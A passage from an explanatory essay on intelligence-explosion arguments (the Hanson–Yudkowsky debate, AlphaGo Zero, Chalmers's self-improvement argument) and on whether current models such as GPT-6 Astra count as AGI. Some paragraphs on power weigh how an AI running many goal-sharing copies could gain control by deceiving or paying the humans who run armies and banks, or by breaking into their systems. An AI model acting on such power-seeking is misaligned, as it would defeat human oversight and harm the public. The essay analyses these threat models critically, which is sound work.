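|---|---|---|
| The ability to do nearly all the mental tasks that people do | The machine can do science, plan, persuade and hack | Rapid self-improvement, because each of many abilities may need separate work |
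| A single quantity of mental effectiveness | Rapid self-improvement, because a machine with more of it could add to it faster | Any particular skill, such as persuasion |
| Skill at prediction and planning | The pursuit of absurd goals by a very capable machine | Scientific research or fluent conversation |

This is a fair complaint about an argument whose conclusion depends on all these steps. Bostrom himself was wary of treating intelligence as a number. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to another critic of the book, quotes Bostrom's example of an AI with an IQ of 6,455. We would have no idea what such an AI could do, since it might consist of special tricks for solving intelligence test questions.

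A reader of *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* replied that a few features of the mind might account for nearly all reasoning ability, and that an AI could improve several of them at once. His example was Tim Ferriss, a self-help author who credits a few habits for his success at languages, investing and writing. Someone else objected that many people try such habits and fail, and that the few who succeed make up explanations for their success. One successful author cannot settle the matter, but the reader is right about improving several features at once, because growth can feed on itself even if intelligence is not a single quantity. The critique's claim that rapid improvement is "highly unlikely" if intelligence means many separate abilities is therefore too strong, though Bostrom's conclusion does need further argument about each ability.

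### Hanson's many modules

Hanson objects that there may be nothing in particular to improve. In the book of their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to make better tools until it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something as important as the invention of animal brains.

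In 2011 Hanson mocked the idea with a story about a "theory of betterness". Someone discovers the theory and uses it to become healthier, richer, better organised and better at improving the theory. Soon this person is good enough at everything to rule the world. The story is silly because "better" covers many unrelated improvements. Hanson thought people who feared a sudden explosion of intelligence were using "intelligence" in much the same way.

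Three years later he set out the positive side of this view in response to Bostrom. He argued that brains and computers both perform mental tasks by combining many modules, and that "intelligence" is a name for doing well at many such tasks on average. A system that does well at a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so there is no one place to improve it. Hanson compared Bostrom's scenario to what someone in the year 1000 might imagine after hearing that "industry" was coming and that it involved iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. Industry actually took thousands of inventions and thousands of people in many places.

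If a project employs a thousandth of the world's AI researchers, and they are as productive as everyone else's, it makes one of every 1,000 improvements in the world. If it keeps its own work secret and uses everyone else's, it has 1,000 improvements to work with and its rivals have 999. To produce as many improvements as the rest of the world, each of its researchers would have to be 999 times as productive as an outsider. Hanson asks what could give a small project such an advantage when the rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can.

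Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces fifteen of Hanson's reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion. These include claims that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference in 60 years of research, that a few geniuses do not produce most scientific progress, and that people overtook other primates mainly by sharing culture. Hanson adds that the scenario resembles a comic book, with a lone genius and a secret laboratory. A reader complained that the works Hanson cites support his claims much more weakly than his unqualified wording suggests, and Muehlhauser, who admired the passage, agreed.

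The joke about betterness also has a weak point. Nobody expects the same mechanism to make both tea and cars better, but mental skills may have more in common. Alexander (2023), in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, compares intelligence to strength. Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, even though strength isn't a single substance. The word summarizes many abilities, such as lifting, gripping and wrestling, that usually go together. When they don't, the word stops being useful, so there may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger.

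Alexander also thinks AI research has found where it can make improvements, and he cites Sutton's bitter lesson. OpenAI trained successively larger networks on a great deal of data, and each was better than the last at a wide variety of tasks. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* replies that AI models are made up of distinct functions, so one has to break up the concept of intelligence to understand them. A commenter on that reply suggested that computing power and data might play the role in AI systems that g plays in people.

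Size improves many skills at once, so it is a serious counterexample to the claim that there is no one place to improve. But it helps Hanson's opponents less than they might hope, because computing power and data are expensive and the richest companies have most of them. A project could pull ahead if it were the only one to know about such a factor, but everyone in the industry knows about size.

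### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go purely by playing against itself. It became superhuman after three days and was stronger than every earlier version. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence against Hanson.

Yudkowsky's first reason was that Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge of each field to matter more than a system's design. AlphaGo Zero played better without any of the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. Hanson had also expected AI companies to depend on components from a large market of specialised suppliers, but one laboratory had built this program, with a simpler design than its predecessors. Finally, Go programs had gone in about two years from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. This happened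 without any machine improving itself, so Yudkowsky concluded that something like foom does not require self-improvement.

He accepted that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI". His claim was about the speed and simplicity of the advance. He thought that if progress were always going to be slow and tied to one field at a time, even narrow systems should not have advanced like this.

Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a straight line to data. These tools are general in that programmers use them in many fields, but they have not added up to anything like a human mind. Most useful software combines many simple tools with a lot of detail, and managing the detail is the hard part. AlphaGo Zero added one excellent tool to the collection, but Hanson did not see how it could show that the next tool,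 or the one after that, would be the last one needed.

One reader thought this understated the result, because AlphaGo Zero's new method had replaced a set of handmade parts. Another said a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complicated would be stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's side than any single program.

Language models have since supplied a good part of that record, because larger versions of the same basic design now cover a huge range of work. Their simplicity favours Yudkowsky. They do not need Cyc, a hand-built database of common knowledge that Hanson once took more seriously than Yudkowsky did, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. But they are poor evidence that accumulated human knowledge does not matter. AlphaGo Zero could discard the human games because the rules of Go let it generate unlimited new ones, whereas a language model learns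 medicine and law from what people have written, and this dependence on human text favours Hanson.

In a later conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that events like AlphaZero had changed his views a lot. Ngo criticised Yudkowsky's early writing for relying on a powerful abstraction, optimisation applied to itself over and over, and paying too little attention to how messy such abstractions become in practice. They now disagreed about how much ordinary progress would come first, and no longer about whether simple methods can go far. The amount of ordinary progress affects whether one machine could get far ahead of all the others.

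### Is general intelligence all or nothing?

Some people reject the idea that AI will improve gradually. Ruthenis, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, holds that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between, and that a machine that acquires it will become far more capable and work differently from any machine without it.

Ruthenis compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computer imitate any other computer, and to probability theory, where a few reasonable requirements leave only one correct way to reason. A set of rules is either Turing-complete or not, and even very simple rules can be. Ruthenis argues that people have a similarly universal ability to form and use new concepts. They can think of a series of chess moves as a strategy, or a crowd of traders as a market, and then reason about the strategy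 or the market directly. Since new kinds of things keep appearing in the world, any machine that can cope with all of it will need the same ability.

If this is right, skills cannot be separated. Nobody could build an AI that was a genius engineer but not a genius schemer, just as nobody could build one that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

The analogy with Turing-completeness does not show that a general intelligence would have power over the world. A universal machine can still be feeble in practice, as the example of the 1980s home computer showed. Ruthenis accepts that people run into limits of memory and processing but calls these merely quantitative. Power, however, depends on those quantities. Whether a machine could outwit a government depends on how well and how fast it can plan, and a definition of universality specifies neither.

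Ruthenis also grants that general intelligence might be weak when it first appears. Modern humans lived for thousands of years as hunter-gatherers before they built cities. Similarly, the general part of an AI might have little computing power at first, and the system's older habits might override it. Such a machine would look much like one with no general intelligence. This makes the view consistent with the gradual progress we observe, but also difficult to test.

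Language models are the hard case because they can work with names they have presumably never seen. If you tell one that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and ask for 3 plus vulpnftj, it answers 2. Ruthenis suggests that the model has a template for equations and puts the new name into it, and that it has similar templates for philosophy, physics and almost everything else. On this account, it has an enormous stock of methods but cannot create a new one after training.

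Ruthenis also expected systems without general intelligence to be of no real use as researchers. But AI models have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. This is a problem for the view. If those models lack general intelligence, brilliant research does not require it, and a system could be brilliant at engineering without being brilliant at scheming. If they have it, it arrived without the dramatic change in ability that Ruthenis expected to follow. Ruthenis can still say the change is late, but then the view gives little guidance about when to expect it.

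### Self-improvement without a single quantity

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity with no upper limit. MIRI denies that Bostrom needs this, and points to a version of the argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that does without it:

1. People can create systems that are better at programming than people are.
2. Those systems can create systems that are better still, and so on.
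3. Programming ability goes along with various specific reasoning abilities.
4. Unless something gets in the way, those reasoning abilities will therefore increase enormously too.

This is an improvement, because each step is about something researchers can measure. MIRI then lists open questions, including whether the improvements will speed up or keep stalling, whether other important abilities will follow or lag far behind, and whether the whole process will take decades or hours.

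Whether improvements speed up depends on how much each one helps with the next. Suppose an AI's first round of work on itself raises its programming score by 10 points, and each later round achieves a fixed multiple of the round before:

| Each gain compared with the one before | Total gain after 10 rounds | Total gain after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | just under 20 points | just under 20 points |
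| Equally large | 100 points | 200 points |
| 1.2 times as large | about 260 points | about 1,870 points |

Only the last of these three self-improving machines undergoes an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky later wrote a long paper, summarised in the post *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, on whether self-improvement dies out or leads to such an explosion. Part of his evidence is that our ancestors' brains kept growing. Larger brains need more energy, so he infers that extra brain must have been bringing increasing benefits, presumably because the wiring was improving. This is an ingenious argument about evolution, but we can learn much less from it about how hard it will be for a program to find its next improvement, which depends on how many easy improvements are left.

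The link from programming to other abilities is the weakest step in Chalmers's version. In the transfer experiments, training on mathematics sometimes improved performance on other tasks and sometimes worsened it. A machine that excelled at programming could write programs to train itself in persuasion or biology, but it would still need data and some way to tell good answers from bad ones. MIRI itself expects such machines to be uneven in their abilities. A machine that chooses its own improvements would probably learn electrical engineering before impressionist painting, since engineering is useful for more goals.

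### Does more intelligence always bring better results?

People who make the argument spend much less time on the claim that more intelligence brings better results at any goal. The claim isn't true of every goal, though it often seems too obvious to need support.

In draughts, perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. A participant in the discussion of *The Futility of Intelligence* observed that someone who could look up the perfect moves online could therefore draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Perhaps much of life is like this, and success mostly requires a long but finite list of ordinary know-how. More intelligence would help someone learn the list faster but would be of little use afterwards. As evidence, the participant mentioned reports that people with extremely high IQs often have difficult, isolated lives. Someone else replied with studies in which income kept rising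 with IQ as far up as the researchers could measure.

Neither observation helps much with machines, which may be far outside the human range. Games show that the ceiling on skill varies between tasks. A child who knows the trick can always draw at noughts and crosses. In chess the ceiling is far above the best human players, and recent proofs suggest that the same is true in mathematics. Nobody knows where it is for persuasion or political strategy. A general statement about "any goal" hides these differences.

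Kruel suspected that an AI's advantages over people would amount to greater speed and fewer biases, which would be nothing like a person's advantages over a dog. Davis also gave speed little weight, since a slower machine would eventually get the same result. MIRI replied that a fast machine is powerful because it saves time. A community of AI scientists that thought a million times faster than people would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day.

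But thinking is only part of most projects. If a share f of a project consists of waiting for the outside world, and the rest becomes s times faster, then the whole project becomes

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

times as fast. With a millionfold speed-up in thinking, a project that was originally 10% waiting becomes about 10 times as fast, and one that was 1% waiting becomes about 100 times as fast. Only a project with no waiting at all gets the full million. Mathematics and programming come close to that. A drug trial does not, because patients take time to get better, and an election takes place on a fixed date however quickly the candidates think. MIRI acknowledges this with the example of a discovery that requires a new particle accelerator, and adds that it would be unwise to count on such delays for protection. That seems right, since nobody knows in advance how much a fast thinker could achieve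 without waiting for anything.

### Is power a goal like any other?

Even if a machine outdid people at science, it might not be able to gain power. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, starts with the definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. By that definition, he says, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If "intelligence" instead means skill with abstract ideas, physicists do not run the world, and the most powerful people are not the most intelligent.

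Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate, not because he could outwit everyone else. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but he and many people like him helped make Britain a great power. Patel therefore expects automated companies to beat their competitors in the usual commercial ways, and doubts that one AI will outthink everybody. He also notes that developers are mostly training AI systems in skills such as programming, which are not closely related to gaining power.

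The observation about physicists is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that intelligence and power correlate at 0.4 and that both follow a bell curve. The most powerful person in a billion is about 6 standard deviations above average in power, so we should expect them to be 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, which is an IQ of 136. In a world of 8 billion people, more than 60 million would be more intelligent than this leader, even though intelligence helped considerably in gaining power. Chess shows the same pattern. Alexander mentions that Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test, which is high but far from the highest in the world.

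One of Patel's readers replied by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence can be important even if charisma, ambition and luck are too, but the reply establishes only that intelligence is one ingredient. A machine with a great deal of it and none of the others might get no further than Trevithick did.

A more important reply is that an AI is not much like one clever person. A reader of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that human societies have to combine people with different talents and aims, and that power goes to whoever can direct them. An AI could run as thousands of nearly identical copies that share a goal. A single system might also combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feeling for people, a rare combination in humans.

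Copies would cooperate more easily if they do share a goal, but they would also share their mistakes. If eleven independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, a majority of them is right 92% of the time. Eleven copies that always make the same judgement are right only 70% of the time. Real copies would be somewhere in between, because each would have different information. Every copy also needs computing power, so whoever controls the computers has some control over how many copies there are.

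Agreement among the copies would not give them authority over people either. They would have to persuade, pay or deceive the humans who control armies, banks and power stations, or break into the systems those humans use. But if power comes through trust and usefulness, as Patel argues, then an AI that businesses and governments come to depend on is already gaining it, without any brilliant scheme. Hanson replies that companies and nations are already far more capable than any individual, and that law, competition and elections mostly keep them under control. That works only while no single organisation is stronger than all the rest together, so his reply depends on whether one system could get far ahead of the others.

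### Which conclusions survive

Defenders have argued at length that people have a broad capacity that other animals lack, and the growing range of tasks that AI models can do supports the claim that developers can build something comparably broad. They have mostly assumed that this capacity is one thing, that more of it helps with every goal, and that gaining power is the kind of goal it helps with. Several conclusions hold up without those assumptions:

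| Conclusion | Does it need a single general capacity? | What else does it depend on? |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems could overtake people at every skill that matters for gaining power | No | Developers train each skill, or gains in one skill carry over to others |
| AI could speed up AI research | No | Improvements don't become too hard to find, and there are enough chips |
| Many fast copies could do more work than any human organisation | No | The work involves little waiting, and the copies don't all make the same mistakes |
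| One small project could overtake the whole world within weeks | Not strictly, but it is hard to see how else it would happen | Nobody else makes the same discovery |
| A machine that is brilliant at science must also be brilliant at manipulating people | Yes, or else a close link between these two skills | The two skills really do go together in machines |

Anyone who rejects the idea that intelligence is a single capacity therefore has to ask about each skill separately. For persuasion, hacking and military planning, the questions are whether developers are training models in the skill, whether models improve at it without such training, and how far it is possible to surpass people at it. These questions are harder than whether a machine is "more intelligent than us", but researchers can answer them with evidence before anyone builds the machine the original argument describes.

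AI could still be dangerous even if we reject the idea of general intelligence. A system that was superb at breaking into computer networks and mediocre at everything else could shut down hospitals and power grids. The people using it could supply whatever political judgement it lacked.

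## Whether artificial general intelligence has already been built

Some people think developers have already built AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued this in a 2023 Noema essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared language models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could run many kinds of programs. We now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They argued that early language models were likewise already general, and that later models would improve on that generality.

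### The case in *Nature*

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models have general intelligence. The four scholars, whose fields include philosophy, computer science and linguistics, started from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that any exact threshold is arbitrary but that we can still recognise clear cases of general intelligence, such as people, and of its absence, such as pocket calculators.

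They require breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those areas. They do not require perfection, mastery of every task, a human way of thinking or superhuman ability. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence they use:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
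| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs |

They did not think general intelligence required the third level, which few people reach, and they concluded that the leading models had reached the first two. In a 2025 experiment, for example, people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real humans. The case is stronger now than when it was made, because AI systems have since proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

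The evidence comes from many fields, so this is not a simple halo effect. But the four also say that we credit individual people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence". This comparison is less fair than it sounds, because human abilities go together in familiar ways and weak evidence is therefore enough to judge a person. A model that writes a good essay on contract law may still miscount the mugs on a table.

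The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a related point in the discussion at Daily Nous. In a grocery store, a glance is enough to tell that something is a fruit, but if you knew that many people had been working hard to make convincing fakes, you would look more closely, and nobody would call that a bias. Maudlin also argued that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent. This example shows that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence. It is not a serious theory of how language models work, because such a table would be bigger than the visible universe, as Maudlin accepts.

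The four scholars answered several other objections, some more convincingly than others:

- **Models have no bodies.** They reply that we would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story pointed out that their own definition mentions the tasks humans can do, and that some of those involve controlling a body. They could restrict the definition to tasks that don't, but then they would be using a different definition.
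- **Models don't set their own goals.** They compare models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Will Conner replied that general intelligence may well require forming new goals in new situations, and that the comparison assumes it doesn't.
- **Models need far more examples than children do.** They reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. That is true of skill at chess, but anyone who follows Chollet and defines intelligence as efficiency in learning will think the faster learner more intelligent.
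- **Models make things up.** They reply that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. One reader answered that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which of her answers are shaky, whereas a model's errors are harder to anticipate.

### Two declarations about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. At a press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", Information Age reported. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" with the previous model, Astra or the next one, but he was not definite about which. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but it had turned out to be "this blurry thing".

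Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was more definite, posting "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that the psychologist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Huang also had a commercial interest in the claim, though that doesn't make it wrong. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, with 400,000 more to come. Huang evidently did not base his claim on models passing any particular test, since he had already announced AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

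OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Brockman did not show that Astra meets this definition, and the company's own evidence makes it doubtful that it does. In October its coding agents were still failing more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they attempted without help. A great deal of paid work also involves manual work. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans this refers to and what the systems would be smarter at.

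Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and also suggested that it was "sort of" here. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed with the description but thought the term still mattered to OpenAI, which needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, responded on 10 September with AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It found that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test to offer instead. It therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. The table sets several of them against the public evidence:

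| Test | What a system must do | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Converse as a human would | Results from earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers cannot account for | Results from earlier GPT models only |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games | 99.9% with one harness, 62.7% with another |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do the jobs that people are paid for | Not shown; 41.4% to 72.6% on four tests of computer-based work |
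| Wozniak's coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen | Astra cannot take this test without a robot |

Only the ARC-AGI-3 result comes close to a pass for Astra itself. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Before launching the test, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even in games they solved. With the better harness, Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of the levels.

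ARC Prize still does not call Astra an AGI, because the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize had already warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove that a system was an AGI.

The AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Around the same time, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. Someone who says Astra solved the problem is crediting it with the work of both models. This mistake is easy to make when both belong to the same company, and it makes Astra, the model that people can use, look more general than it is.

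Critics can be inconsistent too. Forrester accused Marcus of moving the goalposts by helping to write one definition of AGI and then judging Astra by a different list of ten tasks. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. They published the list at the end of 2024, long before Astra existed, so Marcus did not invent it to exclude Astra. But Forrester is right that some of the tasks, such as writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, are beyond nearly everyone, so a machine could fail at those and still match most people at most things.

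### Levels and scores

A yes-or-no test has to put the threshold somewhere. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a graded scheme called Levels of AGI, which rates how well a system performs separately from how broad it is. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the standards for the upper levels:

| Level | Performance on most tasks |
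|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | Better than 90% of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | Better than 99% of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

In a scheme that rates AI systems by how capable and how general they are, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo counted as a virtuoso but narrow system, while the language models of around 2024 were only "Emerging AGI". By that scheme, a weak kind of AGI has existed for years, and it is more useful to ask which level a system has reached than whether AGI has been built.

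The scheme has five levels of performance but only two of breadth, narrow and general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adapts it by adding a "broad" category between them. This helps classify systems that work in several fields but not most, though somebody still has to decide where each category ends.

A much stricter approach comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use a theory of human intelligence based on a century of factor analyses, and divide it into ten abilities worth 10 points each. A system needs all 100 points to count as AGI:

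| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models are now out of date, but the scoring method still matters. The mathematics part stops at calculus, and GPT-5 already had full marks for it. A later model could therefore gain no points for proving the Riemann hypothesis but several for remembering last week's conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the scoring this way because they want to know whether a machine has the abilities of one educated person, and those rarely include proving famous conjectures. They also exclude physical skills, and they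 do not present the score as a forecast of how much work AI will automate.

Adding the points up lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no long-term memory isn't general, whatever its average. He applies a family of averages to the same ten abilities, each on a scale s from 0 to 100:

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

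With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the weakest abilities matter more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. Fourati's own measure is the average result over all values of p from −1 to 1:

| Way of combining the abilities | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
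| Ordinary average | 27% | 58% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |

Fourati is right that an average can hide a serious gap, but his figures depend heavily on how one treats a score of zero, so the 16% is less precise than it looks. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for long-term memory should reduce its result to 0%. Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with a tiny positive number. If he had used 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 39%. Raising the memory score to 30% would bring it to about 55%, while the ordinary average would rise by only 3 points.

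The choice of scheme can easily decide whether a system counts as AGI. Imagine one that outperforms 99% of skilled adults at eight of the ten abilities, gets 4 points out of 10 for vision and cannot store long-term memories at all:

| Standard | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|
| Breadth and depth, as in *Nature* | Yes |
| Levels of AGI | Yes, at the virtuoso level, if eight abilities out of ten cover "most tasks" |
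| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, because it scores 84 out of 100 |
| The weakest ability | No, because it scores 0 |

People using these standards could agree completely about what the machine can do and still differ on whether it is AGI. Reporting their verdicts as a disagreement among experts about how far AI has come would be misleading.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later framework from Google, raises the more practical objection that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Without those comparisons, nobody can tell whether a system outperforms 50% or 90% of skilled adults, which makes a graded scheme hard to apply.

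### Should researchers stop using the term?

Some researchers would rather not settle on a definition of AGI. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the term makes it harder to choose good goals. Using the same word gives people the false impression that they want the same thing. It also makes choices about values look like technical questions. For example, defining AGI as the ability to do most economically valuable work involves a decision to count economic value and leave out unpaid care for a relative.

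Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a "generality debt", which builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Researchers mean at least eight things by generality, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data and success on tasks not seen in training. A hospital that buys a "general" system still has to decide which tasks it may do, who checks its work and how often it may be wrong. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend many specific goals instead of a single grand one, and want a wider range of people to help choose them.

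This is good advice for anyone planning a research project, but it does not show that the concept of AGI is useless. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that people also disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, and that such disagreement can be healthy, yet nobody concludes that we should stop talking about privacy. Their case depends on the claim that talk about AGI does more harm than good, which they support mostly with examples of hype and poor research. Dropping the word might change less than they hope, because computer scientists chased benchmark scores and exaggerated their results before "AGI" was fashionable.

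Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the goal. They think a useful definition must describe something possible, use "general" consistently, and give researchers a way to measure progress, and that every popular definition of AGI fails at least one of these requirements. Legg and Hutter ask for strong performance across all computable environments, which no machine with finite resources could deliver. Hendrycks and colleagues call human abilities general, which Goldfeder and colleagues deny. OpenAI's definition would require testing a system on an ever-growing list of jobs.

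Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, the ability to learn to outperform humans at any important human task and to do tasks that humans can't. Like Chollet's measure, it depends on how quickly a system learns new skills, so it suits anyone who cares about work that nobody has trained a machine to do.

But somebody still has to decide what counts as "important", and a system may learn some things quickly and others slowly. Astra's quick progress in ARC Prize's games is weak evidence of how quickly it could learn to run a restaurant. Companies could also announce Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as vaguely as they announce AGI.

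In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defended vague goals, arguing that a destination can be clear from afar and vague close up. A hiker can steer towards a mountain from thirty miles away, even though nobody on its lower slopes could point to the exact spot where it begins. In the late 1990s, the term "AGI" was clear enough to distinguish the goal of a broadly capable machine from chess programs, and nobody needed an exact threshold to see that Deep Blue fell short.

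This explains how the term "AGI" could have been useful for decades and then become so troublesome in 2026. It also makes the term less useful now, much as knowing you are on a mountain's lower slopes doesn't tell you how much climbing remains. A hiker needs a map with heights on it, and the equivalent for AI is a list of particular abilities and how reliable each one is.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

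Asking each side how it expects the system to perform on particular tasks can show whether they disagree about facts or only about words. If both expect the same result on every task, they disagree only about what to call the system.

| Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Can a machine without a body be an AGI? | Choosing a definition |
| Must an AGI set its own goals? | Choosing a definition |
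| Are there trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot? | Trying them |
| Can a model that learns by taking notes master a job over a year? | A year-long trial |
| Is a machine that behaves intelligently really intelligent? | A philosophical argument about what intelligence is |

The question about the eight-year-old comes from Walsh, who told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if nobody found such things. He is probably right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, even the best models sometimes failed at questions that people find easy, though they could answer all of them given a few tries. Walsh's prediction is therefore more likely to be right if "fails" means "sometimes gets wrong" than if it means "can never do".

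Brockman's interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning, and wondered whether writing notes was enough. Brockman regarded the method as a detail. He thought it mattered more whether the system can learn from you and adapt to your needs, and that notes had already gone further than anyone could reasonably have expected. People who disagree with him about what "AGI" means could still give a model and a new employee the same job for a year and compare how much each improves.

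No such trial would settle the last question. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, separates what it would be for a machine to be intelligent from how we could find out whether it is. Maudlin's look-up table concerns the first problem, because it is meant to show that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on the answers. Someone who accepts this could watch a machine succeed at every job on Earth, have no reason to expect it to fail at the next one, and still deny that it was intelligent.

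*Turing cycles* (2026), another reply to the article in *Nature*, objects that the four scholars slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and concludes that their question is the bigger problem. That conclusion seems right for most practical purposes. The computer scientist Ben Recht told Science News (*As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*) that it doesn't matter whether models are generally intelligent, because attempts to measure this don't show what people can use them for. An employer who wants a model to handle invoices needs to know its error rate on invoices and the cost of processing each one.

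The word "AGI" matters when money or legal rights depend on it. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used to refer to AGI, and the Stratechery interviewer remarked with some relief that he thought the term had been removed. Two companies could have agreed on everything a model could do and still fought in court over whether it was an AGI. A contract that specified tasks and a success rate would leave them much less to argue about.

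## Predicting the shape of advanced AI systems

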